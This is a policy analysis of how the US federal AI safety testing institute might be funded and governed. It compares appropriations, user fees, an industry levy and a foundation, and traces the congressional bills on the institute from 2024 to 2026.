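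Methods of measurement are a separate problem, because once somebody has worked out how to measure whether an AI agent resists hijacking, everyone can use the method, so nobody has much reason to pay for developing it. Economists call such a method a public good. If a reliable test cost $1 million to develop and saved each of 20 banks $200,000, the banks together would gain $3 million after paying for it, but a bank that developed it alone would lose $800,000. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues similarly that NIST does foundational work that no individual firm will do.

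The Federation of American Scientists (2024) made the same case for businesses outside the technology industry, which cannot develop their own tests. It had joined about 50 groups in asking the Senate Commerce Committee to write the institute into law. In their letter, the groups argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because of the risks, and that voluntary standards would encourage them to use it.

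This argument has limits, because academics, nonprofits and AI companies already publish many free tests. A test of dangerous abilities also loses its value if developers can train on the questions, so part of it must stay secret. The neglected work is probably less glamorous, such as checking whether existing tests measure what they should and replacing questions that have leaked.

The need for secret information is a better reason for the government to do the testing itself. US law restricts information about nuclear weapon design, so a private evaluator without clearance could not lawfully look up whether a model's answer on the subject was right. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, lists classified intelligence and secure computers among advantages no company can replicate. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal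 action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, applies the same reasoning to state governments, warning against "mission creep" and calling for states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

But the need for secrecy is at least as good a reason for the NSA to do the testing as for the US institute, which leads only on unclassified evaluations. OpenAI proposes to address this by giving the institute access to classified computers and to other agencies' data and staff.

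Officials would need technical advisers even if somebody else ran every test. IFP says the government was unprepared for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. With more staff, the institute might have warned the White House earlier, though this would not have given CISA access.

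Egan and colleagues think this expertise could also prevent an overreaction to an AI disaster. Safeguards take time to develop, and a disaster that caught the government unprepared could set the industry back the way Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

Someone could accept all these arguments and still want AI companies to pay. Developers' incentives are a reason to make testing independent, and the public-good problem is a reason to fund it collectively, but an industry levy could do that. Secrecy and the government's need for advice are reasons for it to employ experts, but the levy could pay their salaries too.

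### Why AI companies ask for it

Before the US institute existed, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* urged Congress to consider more funding for NIST in FY2024, arguing that good measurement would help with audits, companies' internal controls and any later laws. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) recommended a permanent statute for the institute so that it could test American and foreign models for abilities relevant to national security. On its policy page, the company also makes the democratic argument that AI companies should not be the only ones to decide whether their systems are safe.

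Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington in June 2026 to ask for more spending on AI testing. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he also asked lawmakers not to require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Under OpenAI's blueprint from that month, the most capable models would have to undergo the institute's evaluation before release once it had enough staff and expertise, but the institute could only recommend changes.

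The blueprint also sets a time limit. If the institute failed to finish an evaluation because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. On $10 million a year, the institute might miss many deadlines, which would make compulsory testing largely ineffective. By September OpenAI was asking for more, including compulsory pre-deployment evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

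The companies would benefit from their own proposals. OpenAI wants its federal framework to preempt state laws on the same risks, so that it would face one set of rules instead of several. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules that would lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt start-ups, but a company about to cross the threshold would find the duties harder to meet than a rival with an established compliance department.

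The companies' support is therefore weak evidence that government testing protects the public. It is better evidence that testing would not severely damage the industry, since companies that expected such damage would have strong reason to object.

### Private evaluators

AI companies can afford to have their products tested, so taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay instead. The usual reply is that a company that hires its own examiner can choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Anthropic calls the danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones to developers at random.

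ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes further protections. Developers would pay evaluators through a fund that a regulator controls, and no evaluator could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Evaluators would also rotate, with limits on staff moving between them and the companies they examine. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, help fund them and assign them to audits.

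These measures could fix the conflict of interest, but not the lack of private evaluators. ARI sees no healthy private market today, and Anthropic says a mature one has yet to develop. ARI would therefore have government examiners do all the work at first. Later, for each type of risk, a developer would undergo one examination by the government and one by an accredited private firm. If the market grew large enough, private firms would take over most examinations, with the developer choosing one firm and the government choosing a second.

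Even then, ARI would keep government examiners working on some cases in every field. They need the practice to judge whether a private firm has done its job, and officials could compare the examiners' results with the firms' findings. Private evaluation could shrink the institute's budget, but the government would still have to employ people who can run the tests.

### Tests without legal force

People who want strict regulation may consider voluntary testing a waste of money, because a developer can ignore the results or refuse to take part. The Federation of American Scientists warned in September 2026 that relying on voluntary commitments indefinitely could produce a decade of promises and no enforceable accountability.

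Britain's experience is the best answer. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer reports that it found multiple vulnerabilities listed in the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Those documents list none from the US institute. The difference may come from Britain's larger budget and staff, from the turmoil at the American institute, or from what the companies chose to mention. Still, the British case shows that developers will use a voluntary tester's findings when the tester has something to offer them.

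AI testing would still need funding if it had legal force. ARI proposes letting senior officials halt the development or release of a dangerous model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. Anthropic suggests a narrower power, under which an agency could seek a ban if a developer skipped its evaluation or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Either law would need competent testers to supply the evidence. If Congress made testing compulsory without providing more money, the institute would have to examine more models with the same staff.

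David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes any regulator that would test and approve AI. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing such a regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that it would create long queues for testing and approval and put the US at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same constraints. This is a serious argument against compulsory approval, but a much weaker one against the present institute, which cannot make anyone wait. If testing did become compulsory, a small budget would lengthen the queues.

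### Capture by companies or politicians

An institute may come to serve the industry it is supposed to examine. The US institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and both recruit from the same small group of experts. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, describes the movement of staff between the FDA and drug companies as an endemic problem. OpenAI proposes that AI researchers serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. That would bring in scarce skills, but a researcher who expected to return to a developer might hesitate to embarrass it.

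A ban on hiring from the industry would leave the institute with few people who have worked on frontier models. A milder remedy would be to make staff wait before joining a company they have examined. The institute could also commit in advance to publish its results on every model it tests, so that any omission would be noticeable. Tax funding helps too, because no developer can threaten the salaries of the people testing its models.

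Tax funding does not protect testing from politicians, however. Third Way, a centre-left think tank that favours compulsory vetting, complains in *Check Before Launch* that the Trump administration restricted exports of an Anthropic model and later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. It fears that politicized decisions could even let more dangerous models onto the market. ARI alleged in August 2026 that the administration was regularly blocking releases on criteria it had not specified.

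The remedies for political influence differ from those for industry capture. Anthropic would allow an agency to act only on violations listed in law, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a quick appeal to the courts. OpenAI would have the institute's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. That could help the institute get staff and data from other agencies, but it would also bring the director closer to a politician whom the president can dismiss.

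### Speech and bias

Some opponents fear that a body created to prevent disasters will end up judging what AI models may say. Howard Lutnick expressed this fear in 2025 when he complained about "censorship" under the guise of national security. The institute cannot order a developer to change a model's answers, but a poor official score could drive away the developer's customers, especially if federal agencies considered it when buying software.

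One of the five categories of risk in ARI's blueprint is "harmful manipulation", which includes large-scale influence operations, particularly those directed by foreign states. An examiner might slide from testing whether a model can run thousands of fake accounts, which is a question about its abilities, to judging whether a political message is manipulative, which is much more contentious. ARI would also let the regulator add categories of risk but not remove those that Congress had written into law, so the scope could grow more easily than shrink.

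Anthropic's list is narrower. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Congress could address most of the objection by writing such a list into the institute's statute and forbidding the institute to rate lawful political opinions.

The Trump administration has itself given the institute work that touches on political speech. In its reports on DeepSeek, the institute measured how often the models repeated claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and in the FY2027 request the administration promised to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". A consistent limit on such work would cover these projects as well as the ones that worry conservatives.

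### The House letter of 2023

In December 2023, a few weeks after the institute's launch, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST's director. They had learned that NIST planned to fund outside AI safety research through the institute, and they objected that it had not publicly announced a competition for the money. They also criticized the research field because they thought its findings were often self-referential and had received too little scrutiny from outside experts.

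DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) linked the letter to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had advised on President Biden's AI order. It said RAND had deep ties to technology billionaires and to people in AI who support effective altruism. Donors in that philanthropic movement have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risks. The worry was that a new agency with little money or expertise would get both from groups that had already decided which dangers mattered.

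This concern is fair, and it also applies to the campaign for a larger budget. The report by Egan and colleagues, which urges Congress to fund the institute properly, acknowledges support from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate. Their think tank says it keeps sole control over its conclusions. Readers should know that some of the research in favour of public funding relies on private donors, though this does not make the report's argument wrong.

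Critics with different priorities also cited the letter. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) agreed that methods for testing AI safety were contested and lacked scientific validity. The research group concluded that NIST should build a broad consensus on methods that also protect people's rights.

NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organizations in February 2024, including companies, trade groups, universities and civil society groups. Its size makes it harder for one donor or think tank to dominate, although many members have commercial interests of their own. Open competitions for grants, with reviewers from outside the AI safety field, would address the concerns in the letter more directly. A larger appropriation could reduce the institute's reliance on outside groups, but without open competition NIST would just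 have more money to pass to favoured groups.

### NIST or another agency

NIST has worked with industry on standards for more than a century and has no power to punish companies, which makes them more willing to show it their products. But it is bound by ordinary federal pay limits and has little experience with classified work. The NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have more of that experience and more freedom to set pay. ARI suggests that examiners could work under a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules.

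Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, argues that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency like NIST is the way to prevent a licensing system (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). If officials test models in secret, a developer cannot tell what it has to do to satisfy them, and it may feel unable to release a model without their approval. On this view, people who dislike regulation have a reason to fund the institute.

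Moving all testing to the NSA would meet the need for secure facilities, but outsiders would lose most of the published methods that justify treating the work as a public good. Having the NSA and the institute work together, as Senator Budd's office proposed in June, would be a compromise, provided they shared what they learned.

### False assurance

A model that passes an official test may still be dangerous. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful help in one out of every 10,000 conversations. A tester who tries 300 conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^300). The tester would probably report no problem, but the public would receive harmful help about 100 times in every million conversations.

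Good testers look for the prompts most likely to cause trouble rather than sampling blindly. This improves their chances, but they may overlook a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Their methods are also immature. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint of the same title, Khan (2026) objects that many of the measurements, thresholds and qualified assessors the blueprint relies on do not exist yet.

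This weakness is a reason to spend more on research and to describe results modestly. The UK institute sets a good example by describing its findings as a floor, because a successful attack proves that a model has an ability, while a failed one proves much less. Congress could also prevent companies from using a passed test to avoid liability. ARI and Anthropic argue that compliance with federal rules should not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability, and OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbours.

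Funding tests might also give politicians an easy way to look active without passing binding rules. Altman's requests in June support this worry, since he asked the government to fund tests but not to require approval. His company's offer of a federal framework also depends on preempting some state laws. But Congress can fund the institute without accepting any of those terms. Future regulators would need its tests and staff, so underfunding it would make good rules harder to write.

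### Four ways to pay

Congress could pay for testing from taxes, charge developers for each test, impose a levy on the whole industry, or let a foundation collect private gifts. It could also combine these options.

| Source | Who pays | Independence from developers | Independence from politicians | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Taxpayers | High | Low | Low, with yearly decisions |
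| User fees | Developers of the models tested | Moderate | Moderate | Good if testing is compulsory |
| Industry levy | All large developers | Moderate to high | Moderate | High if the law fixes the total |
| Foundation | Companies, charities and individuals | Depends on the donors | Moderate | Low |

#### Appropriations

Appropriations suit work that benefits everyone, and they let the institute avoid taking money from AI developers. But they also make the institute depend on a Congress that seldom passes its budget on time and an administration that can slow or redirect the spending. Other federal agencies could help fund the institute by buying evaluations from it, which existing law allows. IFP regards these purchases as a stopgap, and they would also tie the institute's work to what its customers wanted to know.

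#### User fees

A user fee pays for a specific benefit to an identifiable recipient, according to the *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023), written for ACUS, the federal agency that studies how other agencies work. The FDA has charged drug companies such fees since 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million for the agency to review a new drug supported by clinical trials, and fees provide roughly two thirds of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs. In return, the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline.

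ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes funding an AI regulator in the same way. Under its plan, the institute would license frontier developers, so they would get something valuable for their fees. The present institute doesn't issue licenses, so charging for its voluntary tests would penalize the companies that cooperate and give the others another reason to stay away.

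User fees would also not cover much of the institute's work. The invented programme in the previous section evaluated 20 models, five of them from China, for about $17 million. An equal fee would be $850,000 a model, but the Chinese developers would have no reason to pay for evaluations they had not asked for, so $4.25 million would have to come from elsewhere. Standards and advice to other agencies also have no obvious customer.

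The FDA's experience with user fees gives both sides some support. BioCentury's *The case for scrapping user fees* (2025) acknowledges that fees give the agency predictable money and insulate it from a fickle Congress. But it objects that the fees, a temporary fix for a backlog, have become permanent and keep expanding, and it would prefer taxpayers to cover the whole cost. When the first Trump administration wanted fees to cover the full cost of reviews, drug industry officials worried about how that would look, according to Pink Sheet's *100% User Fees*. The AI Now Institute sees ethical concerns in relying on corporate fees to support testing.

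Fees can affect an agency's behaviour even when they don't buy favourable decisions. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees companies pay, and companies ask for faster reviews. An AI institute with the same arrangement might face pressure to shorten its tests. Congress could reduce that pressure by setting the deadlines itself.

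#### An industry levy

Under a levy, every large developer would pay according to its size, whether or not the institute had tested its models that year. The government already funds the supervision of auditors in roughly this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects most of its money from listed companies, in proportion to their market value, rather than from the audit firms it inspects.

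Suppose five AI developers had combined revenue of $100 billion and the largest earned half of it. To raise the $84 million that IFP recommends, the government would charge each developer 0.084% of its revenue, and the largest would pay $42 million. If that company left the market, the rate for the rest would double to 0.168%, but the institute's income would stay the same. If the government had fixed the percentage instead of the total, the institute would lose half its budget when the company left.

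A levy is safer than voluntary payments because no developer could withhold its share to punish an unfavorable report. But the developers would all have an interest in keeping the budget small, and they would have a strong claim to be consulted about how the institute spent it. They might also object to paying for research on Chinese rivals. Anthropic's common industry fund and ARI's regulator-controlled fund use similar mechanisms, but both are meant for private evaluators, so Congress would have to adapt them to pay for a government institute.

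A levy would not shield the institute from politics either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than annual spending bills, but in 2025 Congress still nearly halved the amount it could take.

#### A foundation for NIST

The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could ask for and accept gifts to support NIST's mission but would not be a federal agency (U.S. House, *EPIC Act*, 2025). Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in both chambers in 2025 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*). The American Institute of Physics reported that an earlier version gave the foundation an unpaid board of 11 people from universities, industry, standards bodies and other fields.

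A foundation could act faster than an agency in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* cites the private foundation that supported the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the COVID-19 pandemic. But setting one up may take a while. Congress authorized a similar foundation for the Energy Department in 2022, and its first board took office only in May 2024.

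Gifts are the least dependable of the four sources, since a donor can stop giving at any time. Donors may also prefer to pay for research on the risks that interest them, which would revive the concerns in the House letter. AI companies could be among the donors, which could create conflicts of interest. In an endorsement of the bill published in House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that the board would have to prevent such conflicts and stressed that private money should supplement public funding, not replace it.

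The institute could sensibly use private gifts for fellowships and conferences but not for evaluations of particular models. If a donor withdrew, the institute would lose a training programme but could still publish its next report. A levy with a fixed total looks like the most stable way to fund evaluations, but Congress can use appropriations now, without creating a new tax or regulator.

### Facts and the role of government

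Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could count the serious flaws the institute finds that the developer's staff and private evaluators had missed. If they found almost none over several years, the case for a public tester would be much weaker. They could also have two evaluators examine the same model, one paid by the developer and the other from a common fund, and see whether the developer's evaluator was more lenient. ARI's system of double examinations would routinely produce such comparisons.

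Other factual questions will take longer to answer. Nobody yet knows whether enough private evaluators will appear, how well test results predict real misuse, or whether developers would keep cooperating with an institute that published damaging reports about them. The institute could find out by publishing some, but it would risk losing access to the developers' models.

People could agree on every fact about the institute's performance and still disagree about who should pay for AI testing. Some may think a company should pay to check its own product, as drug companies largely do. Others may regard protection from cyberattacks and biological weapons as part of national defence, which taxpayers fund no matter who causes the threat.

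Some people want elected leaders to direct the institute because its findings may affect national security, while others want it to publish findings that those leaders dislike. People also disagree about whether the government should ever judge a model's answers about politics, and about how much risk justifies delaying a useful product. A study could estimate that a month's delay would lower the chance of a disaster from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, but voters and their representatives would have to decide whether the delay was worth it.

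## How have the parties divided in Congress?

Both Democrats and Republicans have sponsored each of the main bills that would establish the US institute in law. Every committee that has voted on one has approved it, but none has been enacted. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the opposition in the Senate, while in the House the parties disagreed mostly about money. By 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee wanted a larger budget than his party's bill allowed. The harder disputes by then were over state AI laws and compulsory testing.

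| Bill | Sponsors | Spending ceiling for the institute | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, 2024) | 4 Democrats, 4 Republicans, 1 independent | None stated | Committee approval by voice vote |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House, 2024) | 8 Democrats, 4 Republicans | $10 million for FY2025 | Committee approval by voice vote |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House, 2026) | 2 Democrats, 6 Republicans | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | Committee approval, 29 to 0 |
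| Great American AI Act (House, 2026) | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans | $100 million a year, FY2027 to FY2029 | Discussion draft |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican at introduction | None; the Energy Department would run the tests | Introduction |

### The bills of 2024

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The bill lists nine sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

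The bill would have kept the institute's original name and set no spending ceiling. It would have let the institute appoint 30 staff until 2035, according to the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. It also covered matters beyond the institute, including test facilities shared with national laboratories and alliances with friendly governments on AI standards. Ted Budd, the Republican who would defend the institute's public reports in 2026, added a condition that before China could join such an alliance, officials would have to report on how its membership would affect national security and human rights.

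The House bill was narrower. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in September 2024 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the leaders of the House Science Committee, Republican Frank Lucas and Democrat Zoe Lofgren. U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have authorized $10 million for a single year, FY2025, ended the programme after six years, and renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors besides Obernolte.

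The House committee approved the bill by voice vote on 11 September, but some Democrats thought its $10 million figure was too low. Lofgren, who had cosponsored the bill, said it "significantly underfunds" the work and regretted that the name no longer included the word "safety". Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, proposed removing the figure so that Congress could provide more. She pointed to the larger sums Britain and Canada were spending, then withdrew her amendment before a vote.

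Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" for now, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. He said NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work in FY2024. NIST later put its AI funding for FY2025, a year of flat budgets, at $51 million, so Lucas was either mistaken or counting something much narrower. He also called an authorization without a figure a blank check, but appropriators would still have set the amount. The Senate bill, which had four Republican sponsors, didn't include a figure either.

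Outside Congress, support for the institute was broad. Two days before the Senate committee voted, 50 groups wrote to the leaders of both committees asking them to authorize it. The Federation of American Scientists presented the letter with ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill that week, according to Transformer. Supporters therefore included both companies whose models the institute would test and groups that wanted closer scrutiny of them.

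### Cruz's objections

Cruz was the Commerce Committee's senior Republican. When the committee considered the Senate bill on 31 July 2024, he called the institute "radical" and objected that the bill would write into law a body controlled by political appointees and people from large technology companies, MeriTalk reported. He also saw the bill as a way to preserve President Biden's AI order, which Republicans had promised to repeal in their election platform that month.

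He also feared that federal agencies would use the bill to make secret international agreements and bring European-style regulation to the United States. Cantwell answered that the agreements were nonbinding. She wanted officials to remain free to promote American interests abroad.

Republicans on the committee mostly voted with Cruz on his amendments. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that the committee rejected an amendment to rescind Biden's order 14–12, along party lines. Young was the only Republican to vote against another amendment, which would have required agencies to get approval from both chambers before signing international AI agreements.

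Those votes concerned Biden's order and foreign agreements. Cruz seems to have had less support on the institute itself. He tried to remove the provision that would formally establish it, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) describes an amendment that would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and similar policies, and reports that no other senator supported it. That is hard to reconcile with a 14 to 12 vote, unless the two reports describe different amendments. If they do, Cruz's Republican colleagues were willing to vote against Biden's order but not to give up the bill.

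The committee adopted two of Cruz's amendments, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). One, which he called "no woke AI", restricted what federal agencies could say about race and bias in their AI policies. The other aimed to keep people with ties to big technology companies out of AI policymaking.

The committee then approved the institute's bill by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records names. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that senators at the same meeting took a roll call on a different AI bill, to give researchers access to computing power, and approved it 19 to 7. The institute's opponents let its bill pass without a recorded vote.

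On 8 August, a few weeks after her party promised to repeal the order behind the institute, Blackburn issued a press release about the Commerce Committee's passage of the bill. It listed the institute's authorization among the bill's achievements (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*, 2024).

### Why neither bill became law

By autumn 2024 both bills had cleared committee, but the two chambers still had to agree on one text. House Democratic staff expected negotiators to be able to resolve any difficulties. In October ITI and ARI (2024) wrote again, this time to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, and asked them to pass a law before the Congress ended.

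Congress had little time left for separate votes, so supporters hoped to attach the institute to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were even more optimistic than Democrats that some version would become law. Schumer and the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, were discussing a larger package of AI measures for the same purpose. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the package never materialized when the final text of the defence bill came out on 7 December.

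Schumer said that Senate Republicans had walked away after the elections. Axios attributed the failure to a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, who viewed the AI bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. A few senators can block such bills because leaders usually add unrelated measures to the defence bill only if the senior members of the responsible committees agree. This gave Cruz more power over the final text than his single vote in committee.

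The election also gave Republicans more to gain by waiting. From January 2025 they would control the White House and both chambers, and Cruz would chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill on 18 December, too late to be included in the defence bill, and both chambers' bills lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January.

Young planned to try again and offered to "call it something else" if the name was the problem. He also said there had "never been a person that has offered a substantive objection" to the policy. But Young was advocating for the policy, and Cruz's complaint about international agreements was a substantive objection, whether or not it was right.

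### The House committee's vote of June 2026

Obernolte introduced a new bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026. His first cosponsors were one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, the new chairman of the House Science Committee. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Republicans went from a minority of the cosponsors in 2024, when Biden was president, to a majority in 2026. The numbers are small, and the 2026 bill went to a vote only a week after its introduction.

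The committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June. Lofgren, still the senior Democrat, called it "critical legislation" (Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*). Members also accepted three Democratic amendments by voice vote. According to the House Science Committee, these added standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

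The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. That is twice the limit Congress set for FY2026, but $7 million less than the Trump administration requested for FY2027. If the bill passed unchanged, appropriators would have to exceed the authorization to grant the full request. The last year's money might be of little use, because the institute's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the legal basis would expire in December 2031, less than three months into FY2032.

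Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the duties in his bill. He offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor.

Babin went further in his prepared remarks, fully supporting the amendments to raise the authorization and saying that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments" (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). But he did not want the amount to undermine the bill's later progress, and he promised to work with the sponsors to get it right. This suggests that he expected resistance to a larger sum outside the committee, although he did not say from whom.

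Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a limit on hiring technical experts. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets the commerce secretary appoint as many ordinary employees as necessary, but no more than 15 technical experts, whom the secretary could hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay as much as the vice president. Since the institute competes with AI companies for a small group of specialists, this limit could matter as much as the budget. If each expert cost $300,000, including benefits, 15 would use less than a quarter of the $20 million.

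The bill would also allow the institute's director to publish evaluations but not require it, so it would not have prevented the reported halt to publication in June. The secretary would have to send two congressional committees an annual report that included the institute's budget, which might finally show how much it receives. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

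The unanimous vote is good but limited evidence that the committee's members were comfortable with the institute. Thirty-five members voted on some of the other bills that day, so at least six missed this vote. The chairman can also keep contentious matters off the agenda. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said of a different bill, on data centres' energy and water use, that "the majority threatened to pull the bill" if she offered an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities. Her account suggests that some of that day's agreement came from pressure not to offer amendments.

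### How the institute became tied to state AI laws

On 4 June 2026, three weeks before the committee's vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate proposal, a 269-page discussion draft titled U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first title, on frontier AI governance, covers the institute. FedScoop reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029, the same yearly sum that Obernolte later proposed in committee. The draft would also let the institute pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits allow, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site.

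The same draft would preempt, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The preemption would last three years, about as long as the institute's authorization. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI models.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

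In return, large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could be liable for up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements.

A member of Congress would have to vote on all of this together, so a vote count would not show why members voted as they did. Suppose a Democrat wants $100 million for the institute but thinks states should keep their AI laws, and a Republican accepts preemption but opposes new duties for developers. Both might vote against the bill, though neither objects to the institute. Another member might support it only to get rid of the state laws.

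ARI's position is much like the first of these. It helped organize the 2024 letter supporting the institute and has asked Congress for more money for federal AI testing, but its president, Brad Carson, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but opposed its preemption of state laws.

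Cybersecurity Dive reports that Democrats in Congress criticized the draft's preemption, while Republicans objected that regulation could undermine innovation. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Preemption had already failed twice on its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a provision championed by Cruz from a budget bill. The provision would have withheld some federal money from states that heavily regulated AI companies (Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*). Blackburn, one of the Republican sponsors of the institute's 2024 bill, led the effort to remove it. The count exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was certain to fail. Supporters tried again with that year's defence bill. President Trump and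 leading Republicans wanted preemption included, but negotiators left it out after resistance from both parties, MeriTalk reported.

The Science Committee's narrower bill avoids most of this dispute because it would not override state AI laws in general. It would only stop federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a developer gives the institute about an activity to regulate that activity. Members can therefore support the institute through this bill without taking a side on preemption, but it offers the institute a fifth as much money as the wider draft.

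House members have also put the institute into other broad legislation. H.R. 8516 would codify it alongside scholarships and teaching programmes in AI. Obernolte and Trahan drew a separate bill from their draft. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July that this bill proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. By September the two members were promoting it as the Frontier Act.

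### The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. A developer that deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

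| | AI Security and Innovation Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce, through NIST | Energy |
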